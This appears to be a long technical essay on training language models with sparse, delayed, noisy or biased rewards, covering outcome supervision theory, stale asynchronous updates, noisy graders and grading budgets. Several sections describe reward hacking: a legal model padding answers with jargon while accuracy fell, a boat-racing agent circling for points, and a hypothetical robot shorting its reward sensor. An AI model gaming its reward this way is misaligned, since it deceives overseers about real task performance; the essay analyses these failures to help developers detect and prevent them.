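Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision can be nearly as good for a learner that works from a fixed log of past attempts. The method resembles working out the prices on a menu from a pile of restaurant bills that show only totals. One bill reveals little about the price of the soup, but enough bills with different combinations of dishes make it possible to work out the prices. Similarly, the learner finds step rewards that add up as closely as possible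 to the recorded totals, then gives them to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With high probability, the error in its estimate of a policy's total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of logged attempts, |R| the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the accepted chance of failure. C measures how well the log covers what a new policy would do. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the log.

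Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, the policy's actions don't affect what it faces next, and the logged actions were chosen at random. A new policy that always picks one particular action at each step takes that action twice as often as it appears in the log, so C is 2. But the policy's full 20-action sequence appears in only about one in a million logged attempts. Earlier theory suggested that outcome supervision might need coverage of whole sequences, but Jia and colleagues show that coverage of individual steps is enough.

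The difficulty was that errors in estimated step rewards could cancel out in the total. If a diner overestimates the price of the soup and underestimates the price of the fish by the same amount, a bill with both still adds up. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors either show up in other totals or do no harm, because different attempts pass through the same state and then continue in different ways. The proof assumes that step rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one.

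"Nearly as good" is also generous. The bound allows the number of attempts to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so a task twice as long might need eight times as many attempts. Theorists consider this "polynomial" growth modest, but a developer might not. The result is less reassuring for language models. If the state is everything the model has written so far, two long responses rarely share a state after the first few words. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole responses, which can require an enormous amount of data.

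Developers can also use outcomes to grade individual steps. They stop an attempt partway, let a policy finish it many times, and record how often it succeeds. If the success rate is 50% before a step and 70% after it, the step has an advantage of 0.2. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding steps by their advantage preserves the best policy. Rewarding them by the success rate after them, here 0.7, can make a worse policy score highest. A poorly designed remedy for delay can therefore change the goal of training, which the delay itself did not do.

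Chen and colleagues study learners that must gather their own data. They give an algorithm that needs a polynomial number of attempts with outcome feedback, provided a single mixture of experience would cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse than step-by-step feedback.

In this problem, the learner guesses a direction in a space with d dimensions. The first reward rises as the guess gets closer to a hidden target, and the second falls by the same amount, so the total is the same for every guess except for a bonus when the guess is very near the target. With one choice of settings, a poor guess might earn 0.27 and then 0.40, and a better one 0.50 and then 0.17, for the same total of 0.67. Only the right guess earns more, with a total of 0.80.

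A learner that sees both rewards can follow the first one to the target in a number of attempts that grows roughly with d², whereas one that sees only totals has to guess until it hits the target, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d.

This is compatible with the positive results for outcome feedback, because the number of attempts they allow depends on how much experience is needed to cover the task. The game has exponentially many possible guesses, each leading to a different state, so no manageable amount of experience covers them all. The guarantees still hold, but they allow for exponentially many attempts. Step rewards make the game easy because they reveal the simple relationship between a guess and its closeness to the target, so the learner doesn't need coverage. Step-by-step grading should therefore help most where intermediate results contain clues that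 are lost in the total.

### Updates from an outdated policy

When developers train a large model, some machines usually generate answers while others compute updates. If the two groups take turns, many machines sit idle until the longest answer is complete, so developers often run both at once. The answers are then *stale*, because the policy has been updated at least once since it generated them. Answers also become stale if training continues while a slow grader scores them.

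Staleness matters more for the policy gradient than for the choice between methods A and B. An old evaluation of method B is as good as a new one because B has not changed, but a gradient computed from old answers describes how to improve the policy that wrote them, rather than the current policy. Trainers partly correct for this by giving more weight to tokens that the current policy is more likely to write than the old one was, and by limiting the effect of extreme weights.

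A lag of a few updates seems to do little harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of training, analyses 365,120 responses from runs that allowed a lag of up to three updates. Fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time and responses one update old 55.6%, but the gap vanished when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems produce more stale responses because they take longer to answer, so an update is more likely to arrive before the response is finished. This comparison doesn't measure how well a policy learns from stale responses.

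Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured learning directly by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with different limits on lag. Early progress was slower with higher limits, most clearly at eight updates. They also found that completed answers can become stale while waiting in a queue. A method that discards surplus answers from the queue matched the accuracy of training without overlap and used 47% less GPU time.

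Larger lags can make training fail altogether. In the *GAC* (2026) experiments, at a lag of 16, the standard group method and two improved versions performed much worse than training with fresh answers. At a lag of 32, the standard method collapsed. The paper's own correction kept training stable at both lags.

The limit on lag varies with the learning rate (the size of each update), because the mismatch depends on how far the policy has moved. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the lag and the learning rate in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics with the standard group method and no special correction for staleness. The machines that wrote answers received a new copy of the policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

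| Updates between copies | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the largest stable learning rate in the table. Training was stable even at an interval of 32 when the learning rate was slightly lower, and runs at 8 × 10⁻⁸ and below continued for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. So training can stay stable despite a lot of staleness if the policy learns in small enough steps, but smaller steps also slow learning.

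Among the runs that collapsed, when they collapsed depended on the learning rate, not the interval. Some improved at first and then lost their gains, so a developer who stopped such a run early would see only the improvement. Song and colleagues warn that a longer period of rising reward may only mean that the collapse comes later.

### When delay changes what a policy learns

In these experiments, staleness affects how fast a policy improves and whether it keeps improving. A policy that collapses has lost a skill, and nothing in the results suggests that it has acquired a different goal. Waiting and long chains also mostly add time. But delay can change what a policy learns if it affects which evidence the policy is trained on.

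Joulani and colleagues assume that the wait for a verdict doesn't depend on the result. This is often false for forecasting questions. "Will the two companies merge by the end of December?" can be answered yes on the day of the merger, but it can't be answered no until the year ends. Suppose that 30 of 100 such questions will end in yes, at an even pace through the year. If a policy is trained on the questions settled by the end of June, its data will contain about 15 yeses and no noes, so it will learn to predict yes far too often. Training on the remaining verdicts would correct the error, but the developer has to wait for them.

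Discarding stale answers can bias the evidence in a similar way. Hard problems take longer to answer, so a rule that removes the oldest answers removes more of the hard ones. Li and colleagues warn that this could tilt training towards short, easy examples. Their method therefore does not count the time an answer took to write against it if the updated policy would still be about as likely to write the answer's earlier parts.

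Ord and Patel suspect a subtler effect, that sparse feedback produces narrow skills. Patel suggests that a model may solve a coding problem by matching it to a familiar type when a more general approach would also work. Both methods pass the tests, but the shortcut turns up more often in training, so the updates strengthen it until the general approach rarely appears. This is a conjecture, and the cause may be less the delay than tests that a shortcut can pass, since faster feedback from the same tests would reinforce the same shortcut.

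Chen and colleagues prove that a learner can permanently credit the wrong step for a reward. In their example, the first of two steps always earns 0.20. At the second, action 1 earns 0.20 and action 2 earns 0.19, but the learner sees only the total. It starts with two theories, the true one and a false one in which the first step earns nothing, action 1 earns 0.38 and action 2 earns 0.39. If it takes action 2, the total is 0.39 under both theories, so the learner can't tell which is true.

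A learner that settles on the false theory will keep choosing action 2, and every total it receives will be consistent with that theory. Trying action 1 would reveal the mistake, because it earns a total of 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38, but the learner has no reason to try it. In the worst case, it keeps choosing the inferior action however long it trains. Separate grades for the two steps would expose the false theory after one attempt. More exploration would also expose it, even with only the totals. Chen and colleagues' algorithm acts on whichever theory predicts the highest total among those that fit the data, so it tries action 1 and discovers the mistake.

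## The view that noise and cost only slow learning

A developer who can't wait for an accurate verdict may have to accept a less accurate one or pay an expert for an early opinion. One school of thought holds that noise and cost slow learning but don't change what the policy eventually learns. On this view, random errors cancel out over enough attempts, so noise only reduces the information in each verdict. An expensive grader gives fewer verdicts for the same money. A large enough budget would overcome both problems by buying more verdicts.

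### What random errors do to an average

Suppose a fraction *a* of a method's attempts are good. The grader accepts good attempts at one rate and bad attempts at another (its false positive rate), whatever else the attempts contain. The method's average reward is

a × (acceptance rate for good attempts) + (1 − a) × (false positive rate)

which rearranges to

false positive rate + J × a

J is again the first acceptance rate minus the second. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive this formula for RLVR in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The false positive rate adds the same amount to every method's average, so it doesn't affect how the methods compare. J shrinks the differences between the averages. If J is positive, the method with the highest true reward still has the highest proxy reward.

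The policy in the earlier example has two methods, A (right 60% of the time) and B (right 30%). A grader that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With this grader, method A's average reward is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 and method B's is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. A still gets more reward than B, but the gap has narrowed from 0.30 to 0.18.

A narrower gap takes more attempts to detect. With a perfect grader, the gap is twice its standard error after about 20 graded attempts per method. With the noisy grader, this takes about 60. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with 1/J². If the grader is wrong 45% of the time in each direction, J is 0.1 and the developer needs about 2,200 attempts per method.

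The error rates can also differ between questions, as they do in El Mansouri and colleagues' model. The group method compares only answers to the same question, so the better answers still score higher on average for any question where J is positive.

### Rate or fate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument about averages into a theory of training. It considers a single question, which the policy answers badly with probability p, and derives how p changes under the group method.

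A good answer earns J more than a bad one on average. The group method divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the difference in average advantage is J/σ. The update can use this difference only if the policy produces both good and bad answers, so the push towards good answers is J/σ times p(1 − p). The push acts on a parameter, and a change in the parameter moves p by an amount that is itself proportional to p(1 − p), because a policy that almost always does the same thing is hard to shift. Together these steps give

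dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is positive, bad answers die out and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts with no tendency to improve.
- If J is negative, bad answers take over.

Within the first regime, noise slows learning but does not change its eventual outcome. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about 1/J times as long, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training required. Their equation implies that the slowdown can be much worse near the end. If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, a policy that is right half the time improves at 60% of the speed it would have with a perfect grader. This falls to about 41% when the policy is right 90% of the time,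 and to about 15% when it is right 99% of the time.

The reason is the division by σ. If nearly every answer is right, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, so σ is small and the rare failure has a large effect on the update. False negatives keep the rewards varying, so σ stays larger and rare failures lose this extra effect. In the long run, cutting the share of bad answers tenfold takes about three times as much training with a perfect grader, and ten times as much with one that makes false negatives.

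To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program it wrote against tests and flipped the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
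|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. Training with a grader only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed almost all of the model's skill, while training with a grader whose J was just 0.3 still improved it. Accuracy rose throughout training in every setting with positive J, but training stopped while the noisy runs were still far behind the clean one, so it is unknown whether they would eventually have caught up.

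### Are false positives worse?

The two graders with a J of 0.3 did not do equally well, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are the more dangerous error. Their equation suggests a narrower conclusion. Suppose the untrained model makes 1,000 attempts, of which about 128 are good. The grader with only false negatives accepts about 38 attempts, all of them good. The grader with only false positives accepts all 128 good attempts and about 610 bad ones, so only 17% of the attempts it rewards are good. If all problems were equally hard, learning would start about 2.3 times slower with the second grader.

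The comparison reverses when the policy is right more than half the time, because most attempts are then good and false negatives obscure the difference between good and bad attempts more than false positives do. The theory's long-run rates also favour the grader with only false positives. So the experiment may show only that false positives are worse on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also tried unequal error rates on a coding task, and they caution against concluding from the results that one kind of error is generally preferable.

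Their main experiments used equal error rates and a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on basic Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they had a fixed probability of reversing every test result for the whole group of answers. Up to a probability of 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30%, it was 2.0 points below the clean run. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

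A reversed group produces exactly the opposite update, so when 20% of groups are reversed, the average update still points in the right direction but is 60% of its normal size. Errors in individual verdicts seem to do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual verdicts, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups, although they made only two runs with individual reversals.

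The way the group method calculates advantages probably explains this. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. Reversing all eight verdicts leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. Reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven +0.4, so the policy learns to avoid a right answer. These mistakes should average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

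### Where more training doesn't help

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the model it started as, so that it doesn't lose other skills. Researchers call this the KL penalty, after a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Random grading errors weaken the reward's effect but leave the penalty unchanged, so the policy settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that its final accuracy is lower than with a perfect grader, however long it trains.

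Their formula gives the size of the loss. If the starting model gets a question right 30% of the time and the penalty is very strong, with a weight of 2, the policy settles at 54% accuracy with a perfect grader and 44% with one that errs 20% of the time in each direction. Lowering the weight to 1.2 brings accuracy with the noisy grader back to 54%. The developer can therefore recover the lost accuracy on this question, but only by letting the policy move further from the starting model relative to the strength of the grader's signal.

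A developer who knows the grader's error rates can also correct for them. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates for existing reward models and adjusted the updates, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

Without correction, accuracy losses under a fixed budget vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Part of this may come from the training setup, which left out a standard limit on update size. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The theory therefore omits some property of the model that affects how much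 noise it can tolerate.

More grading also can't help with questions the policy never gets right. If p is 1, Rad and colleagues' equation gives no change, even with a perfect grader, so paying for more verdicts on failed attempts isn't enough to teach the policy a new skill.

### Many cheap grades or a few good ones

With a limited budget, a developer has to choose between grading many attempts roughly and grading a few carefully. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for this choice in *On Training in Imagination*. They derive it for policies trained in a learned simulation, but it applies to ordinary policy gradients too.

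They assume that grading errors are independent and average zero. (Random flips of a pass-or-fail verdict meet the second condition once the developer has corrected for the false positive rate and J.) Such errors leave the expected update unchanged. They add variance, up to a limit proportional to the noise variance of each grade divided by the number of attempts graded. Since a fixed budget buys fewer grades at a higher price, the limit is lowest for the grader with the smallest value of

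price × noise variance

Suppose a student charges $1 per grade and a specialist charges $5, and the noise variance is 4 for the student's grades and 1 for the specialist's. Price times variance is 4 for the student and 5 for the specialist, so the student is the better buy. With $100, the developer can buy 100 student grades, whose average has a noise variance of 0.04, or 20 specialist grades, whose average has a noise variance of 0.05. If the student's noise variance were 9, the specialist would be the better buy.

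The best choice depends on how quickly noise falls as the price rises. If doubling the price halves the variance, as when a developer hires two independent raters for each attempt instead of one, the price makes no difference. If the variance falls faster than that, the most accurate grades are the best value, and if it falls more slowly, the cheapest grades are. Timor and colleagues also consider a case in which noise falls in a straight line to zero at some maximum price. A grader at half that price is then the worst buy, and the developer should choose one of the extremes.

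The rule covers only the variance from grading errors. One reason to prefer cheap grades is that more attempts also average out the randomness in what the policy tries. But on long tasks, generating an attempt may cost more than grading it, which is a reason to prefer more accurate grades.

The rule also depends on the errors averaging to zero. Timor and colleagues prove that if a grader has a bias that changes the direction of the update, grading more attempts reduces the variance but does not remove the bias. For example, a cheap grader that scores long answers too highly will still do so after a million grades.

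*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) reports a pattern consistent with this in ordinary training on labelled examples. The researchers assumed that weak labels from a small language model cost a tenth as much as high-quality ones. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and buying only high-quality labels worked best from $1,024. If the weak labels' errors had been purely random, buying more of them should have kept helping. A likely reason it didn't is that a small model's mistakes follow patterns, which another model can learn.

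### How far a little reliable checking goes

Developers can save more money by choosing which attempts to grade. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) finds that well-chosen rewards can produce near-optimal policies with far fewer labels than full grading requires. The most useful rewards either guide the policy along the best route or help it return to a good one after a mistake.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested selective checking on language models. Without an answer key, a developer can have the model answer each question several times and reward the most common answer. This costs almost nothing, but when they trained models this way, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Rewarding a wrong majority answer made that answer more common, so the majority was wrong more often in later rounds.

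Wang and colleagues then obtained true answers to 20% of the problems, which they chose by measuring how much the true answer would change the advantages in each group. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. Correcting it reverses every advantage if the other three answers are right, but only sets every advantage to zero if they are also wrong. By their measure, the first correction changes the advantages exactly twice as much as the second.

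A developer can't calculate this without already having the true answer, so the practical method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict whether the majority answer is right and how much a correction would matter. CARE keeps the majority answer where it looks reliable, buys the most valuable corrections, and drops the remaining problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

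| Answers used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Majority, with a random 20% corrected | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Majority, with the most valuable 20% corrected | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |

Correcting a random 20% did not prevent collapse and hardly changed the scores. CARE kept training stable with the same number of true answers, and on the largest model it scored within one point of training that used true answers throughout.

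Targeting explains only part of this result. Making the most valuable corrections, identified with perfect knowledge, made no difference to the smallest model's score. CARE also drops doubtful problems, which seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues discarded all the majority answers and trained only on the corrected 20%, every other selection method improved, including random selection. A few reliable grades may therefore do little good if the policy also learns from many bad ones.

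Gupta and Joshi describe other cheap ways to use reliable checks. In JURY-RL, the policy votes on an answer, and a formal proof checker tests whether the winner is correct. Average scores on nine benchmarks came close to those from training with true answers (35.40 versus 35.56 for one model). In another study, a small model rechecked about 10% of the answers that a simple rule had rejected. The developers used the results to estimate the rule's false negative rate and correct for it, which raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%.

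Sparse checking is less effective when a policy has found a bad answer that its usual grader rewards. The survey reports that Egashira and colleagues could prevent collapse in such a case only by using a perfect grader on every second update. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the usual grader.

### When checking is the scarce resource

All of these savings assume that someone can provide reliable grades at a price worth paying. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the main limit on what AI can contribute to the economy. As AI makes it cheaper to produce work, the scarce resource becomes people who can tell whether the work is any good. They model the cost of checking a task as

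wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

The formula includes latency because whoever approves a piece of work is responsible for it until any mistakes come to light. A compiler finds some errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. For the same expert, a task with a latency of a year costs 365 times as much to check as one with a latency of a day. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it, but more experienced experts also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times the wage, checking costs 50% more.

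The cost of automating a task, by contrast, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Catalini and colleagues conclude that AI will be able to do more and more tasks that people can't afford to check, and that competition will push companies to use it for those tasks anyway. Paying experts more wouldn't quickly solve the problem, because people gain experience by doing the work. If AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will learn enough to check it.

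This model is theoretical, and its formula is assumed rather than estimated from data. It also concerns the use of AI more than its training. A law firm that uses AI to draft a thousand contracts may have to check all of them, whereas a grade given during training can improve every contract the AI writes afterwards. Selective checking could therefore make training affordable and still leave the firm short of lawyers to review the drafts.

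Selective checking also doesn't shorten a long wait for results, even in training. Catalini and colleagues warn that the obvious shortcut, having one AI system check another, creates false confidence, because systems with the same blind spots will approve the same mistakes, and adding more of them won't cancel out those errors.

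## The view that systematic error matters most

Random errors cancel out because they are unrelated to what the policy did. But many real graders make errors that follow a pattern. A reward model may overrate long answers, for example, or a set of tests may miss one type of bug. People who consider systematic error the worst difficulty argue that it rewards the policy for behaviour that doesn't deserve it, so training makes that behaviour more common.

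### The two methods under a biased grader

In the earlier example, a policy starts out using method A (right 60% of the time) in 90% of attempts and method B (right 30%) in the rest. Suppose the grader never makes a mistake on A but accepts 60% of B's wrong answers, perhaps because B produces tidy derivations that look right. Method B then earns

0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.72

while A earns only 0.60. The average reward at the start is 0.612, so A has an advantage of −0.012 and B has one of +0.108. Every update, on average, makes B more likely, until the policy uses nothing else.

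| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use B | 10% | 100% |
| Average reward | 0.612 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 30% |
| Wrong grades | 4.2% | 42% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

The random grader in the previous section got 20% of its verdicts wrong, nearly five times the biased grader's initial error rate, and the policy still learned to use A. J does not predict this difference in what the policy learns from the two graders. The biased grader initially accepts every right answer and about 10% of the wrong ones, so its J starts at 0.90, and it is still 0.4 at the end. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts improvement whenever J is positive, but only if the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

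The initial error rate could also be far lower than 4.2%. If the policy started out using B in 1% of attempts, only 0.42% of the grades would be wrong at first, but with enough training the policy would still end up using B.

A systematic error has this effect only when it outweighs the real difference in quality. If the grader accepted 40% of B's wrong answers, B would earn 0.58 and the policy would still settle on A, although slowly, because A would be ahead by only 0.02. If the grader accepted more than about 43%, the policy would settle on B instead. A bias therefore does most harm when the better behaviour is only slightly better.

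### Why averaging leaves the bias

Timor and colleagues derive a formula that shows why more grading doesn't remove a bias. If a developer estimates an update from K attempts, its expected squared distance from the update that the true rewards would give is

Var / K + ‖∇B‖²

Var is the variance of an estimate from a single attempt. B is the average undeserved reward the policy collects, and ∇B is how this average changes as the policy changes. Only the first term shrinks as K grows.

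A bias redirects learning only if it gives some behaviours more undeserved points than others. If a teacher gives every essay five extra marks, B is the same for every way of writing, so ∇B is zero. In the example with two methods, each switch from method A to method B loses 0.30 right answers on average but gains 0.42 undeserved points. The net gain of 0.12 pushes the policy towards method B, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that gain more accurate.

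### Biased graders and hidden common causes

Reward can become linked to a trait other than quality when the grader responds to that trait. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, rewriting an answer in a more confident tone raises its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a new prompt raised the measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

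*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. The paper interprets the result as strategic abstention, so the legal style may have accompanied the loss of accuracy without causing it.

A misleading link can also appear when every grade is fair. Suppose an assistant has a brief mode and a detailed mode, and its developer logs which answers users approve. Users choose the mode, and easy questions make up 90% of those they ask in brief mode but only 20% of those they ask in detailed mode.

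| Mode | Approval on easy questions | Approval on hard questions | Approval in the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Detailed | 85% | 50% | 57% |

The detailed mode is better for both easy and hard questions, but the brief mode has the higher average rating across the whole log, because a question's difficulty affects both which mode the user chooses and the rating. If the log doesn't record difficulty, a policy trained on it may learn to be brief.

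Assigning the modes at random would expose this mistake, because both would get the same mix of questions. The group method of RLVR has a similar effect, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same question. Neither method corrects a grader that favours confidence. A randomised test would confirm that confident answers score higher, and the developer would still have to fix the grader.

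Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study hidden causes of this kind in records of language-model use. A programmer's familiarity with a project, for instance, may affect both which coding assistant they choose and whether its code works. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a developer can recover each model's true average score from two other sources:

- a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, which shows how outputs score when users don't choose the model
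- a simulator that reruns every model on saved prompts, which shows what each would have written

The developer scores the rerun outputs with the rule learned from the experiment and averages the scores. The log can make the estimate more precise, but no log is large enough to replace the experiment. The proof assumes that the experiment covers the kinds of output the models produce and that the saved prompt contains everything about the user that affects the output. The second assumption generally fails in conversations with several turns.

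A grader can also become biased when a hidden cause affects both quality and some other trait. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both better and longer. A reward model trained on ratings of such answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and then reward padding.

### When any reward might be false

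Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask how well any learner can do when the errors in its rewards depend on the situation. They imagine a household robot discovering that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They also cite a real system, trained on a boat-racing game, that went in circles hitting the same targets and lost every race.

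Under their "no free lunch" theorem, no strategy lets a learner that knows nothing about the errors get its worst-case regret below half the largest worst-case regret that any learner could have.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. If these are accurate, the shower is better. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 and 0.4, so the kitchen is better. The robot gets the same feedback in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

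This theorem allows any pattern of error, including a grader that scores everything backwards. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising. It mainly shows that learning from rewards requires some assumption about how the rewards relate to the truth.

Their next result is more troubling because it assumes much easier conditions. At most two situations have false rewards, many situations are good, and the learner can reach any situation and stay there. Even so, with 100 situations where the reward might be false, its regret can be 0.99 per step when the maximum reward is 1. In the worst case, the two errors make a nearly worthless situation look like the best and the best situation look nearly worthless. A learner that treats rewards only as evidence of the true reward does equally badly, because it can't tell from what it observes which two rewards are false.

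This too is a worst case, and two errors in random places would probably do little harm. But optimisation makes the bad case more likely than chance would, because a learner seeks out high rewards, including those that are high because of an error.

Cross-checking can remove the barrier. Suppose the robot can learn about the shower from other places, for example by asking someone in the kitchen, and reports from at most q places are false. It can then find the true reward from one place it knows to be safe, or from a majority vote among more than 2q places. This works if the errors depend on where the robot gets its report, but the majority will be wrong if the errors depend on the behaviour being evaluated, as when all the raters overvalue confidence.

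A learner that can't cross-check its rewards can instead optimise less aggressively. A *quantiliser* chooses at random among the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of taking the highest. Everitt and colleagues prove that its regret is at most about 0.06 per step if 0.1% of situations have false rewards and good situations are plentiful.

They also tested quantilisers on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four tiles were really worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learner averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the best quantiliser averaged 0.77. With one good tile, the best quantiliser averaged 0.38. Choosing at random helps most when there are many more good options than false ones.

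### A small share of false records

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that works from a fixed log after an adversary has changed a fraction ε of the records. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a policy that falls short of the best one by less than a constant times

d · H · ε

H is the number of steps in the task. In the simplest case, d is the number of combinations of situation and action, so the same fraction of false records can do more damage in a more varied task.

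The adversary does damage by concentrating its changes on one action. Suppose a log has 10,000 records of 100 different actions, and the adversary may change 0.5% of them, or 50 records. At least one action has no more than 100 records. If it has exactly 100 and succeeds in 30, the adversary can turn 50 failures into successes and raise its apparent success rate to 80%. The learner can't tell whether the true rate is 80% or 30%. If another action succeeds 55% of the time, then whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. Ten times as much data doesn't help, because the adversary can then change ten times as many records.

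The biased grader in the A/B example has the same effect without an adversary. Only 4.2% of all grades are wrong at the start, but they are all grades of method B, which accounts for a tenth of the attempts, so 42% of B's grades are wrong.

If the log covers every kind of situation and action well, robust statistical methods come close to the theoretical limit without being given ε, the fraction of records that are false, although a gap remains even with infinite data. If coverage is poor, the learner needs a rough estimate of ε. Without one, any method that succeeds on clean data can fail badly on corrupted data, because a method that relies on the records of a rarely tried action when they are genuine will also rely on them when the adversary has invented them all.

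A learner that can make new attempts is better off, since it can try the rare action more often. If the adversary can still change only a fraction ε of all records, false records then make up a smaller share of that action's records. More attempts don't help against the biased grader, which misgrades 42% of B's attempts however many there are. Zhang and colleagues assume a hostile adversary, which is pessimistic. But they also assume a fixed share of false records, which can be optimistic, since that share grew tenfold in the A/B example as the policy changed.

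### Three numbers for a bias

A working paper by Gaikwad (2025), *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, describes biased human feedback with three quantities. The prevalence α is the share of questions on which raters are biased, and ε is how far the bias moves their choices from an even split. The paper considers two possible worlds, in which different answers to the biased questions are best, and the separation γ is the average reward lost by using the policy for the wrong world.

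Gaikwad argues that after n comparisons, in the less favourable world, a learner still falls short of the best policy by at least

(γ / 4) · exp(−n · α · κ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

If raters are biased on 5% of questions and ε is 0.1, this minimum falls to about 0.4% of γ after 1,000 comparisons. The paper's formula therefore suggests that more data would soon make the guaranteed gap negligible, despite the subtitle *Why the Gap Always Wins*. Gaikwad also argues that a learner could close the gap if something flagged the biased questions. The number of comparisons needed would be proportional to 1/(αε²), so halving the size of the bias would quadruple it.

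Neither result seems to follow from the paper's definitions, and correcting the mistake makes the barrier more serious. Suppose that on one type of medical question, raters prefer the first of two answers 60% of the time. This could happen because the first answer is better and the raters are slightly reliable, or because the second is better and the raters are slightly misled. The definitions give 60% in both cases, so more comparisons would measure that figure more precisely without showing which answer is better.

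Flagging the biased questions wouldn't help either, because the developer also needs to know the direction of the bias. In this simple model, one trustworthy verdict on a flagged question would reveal that direction. Real biases may differ in direction from question to question, and developers would then need many such verdicts.

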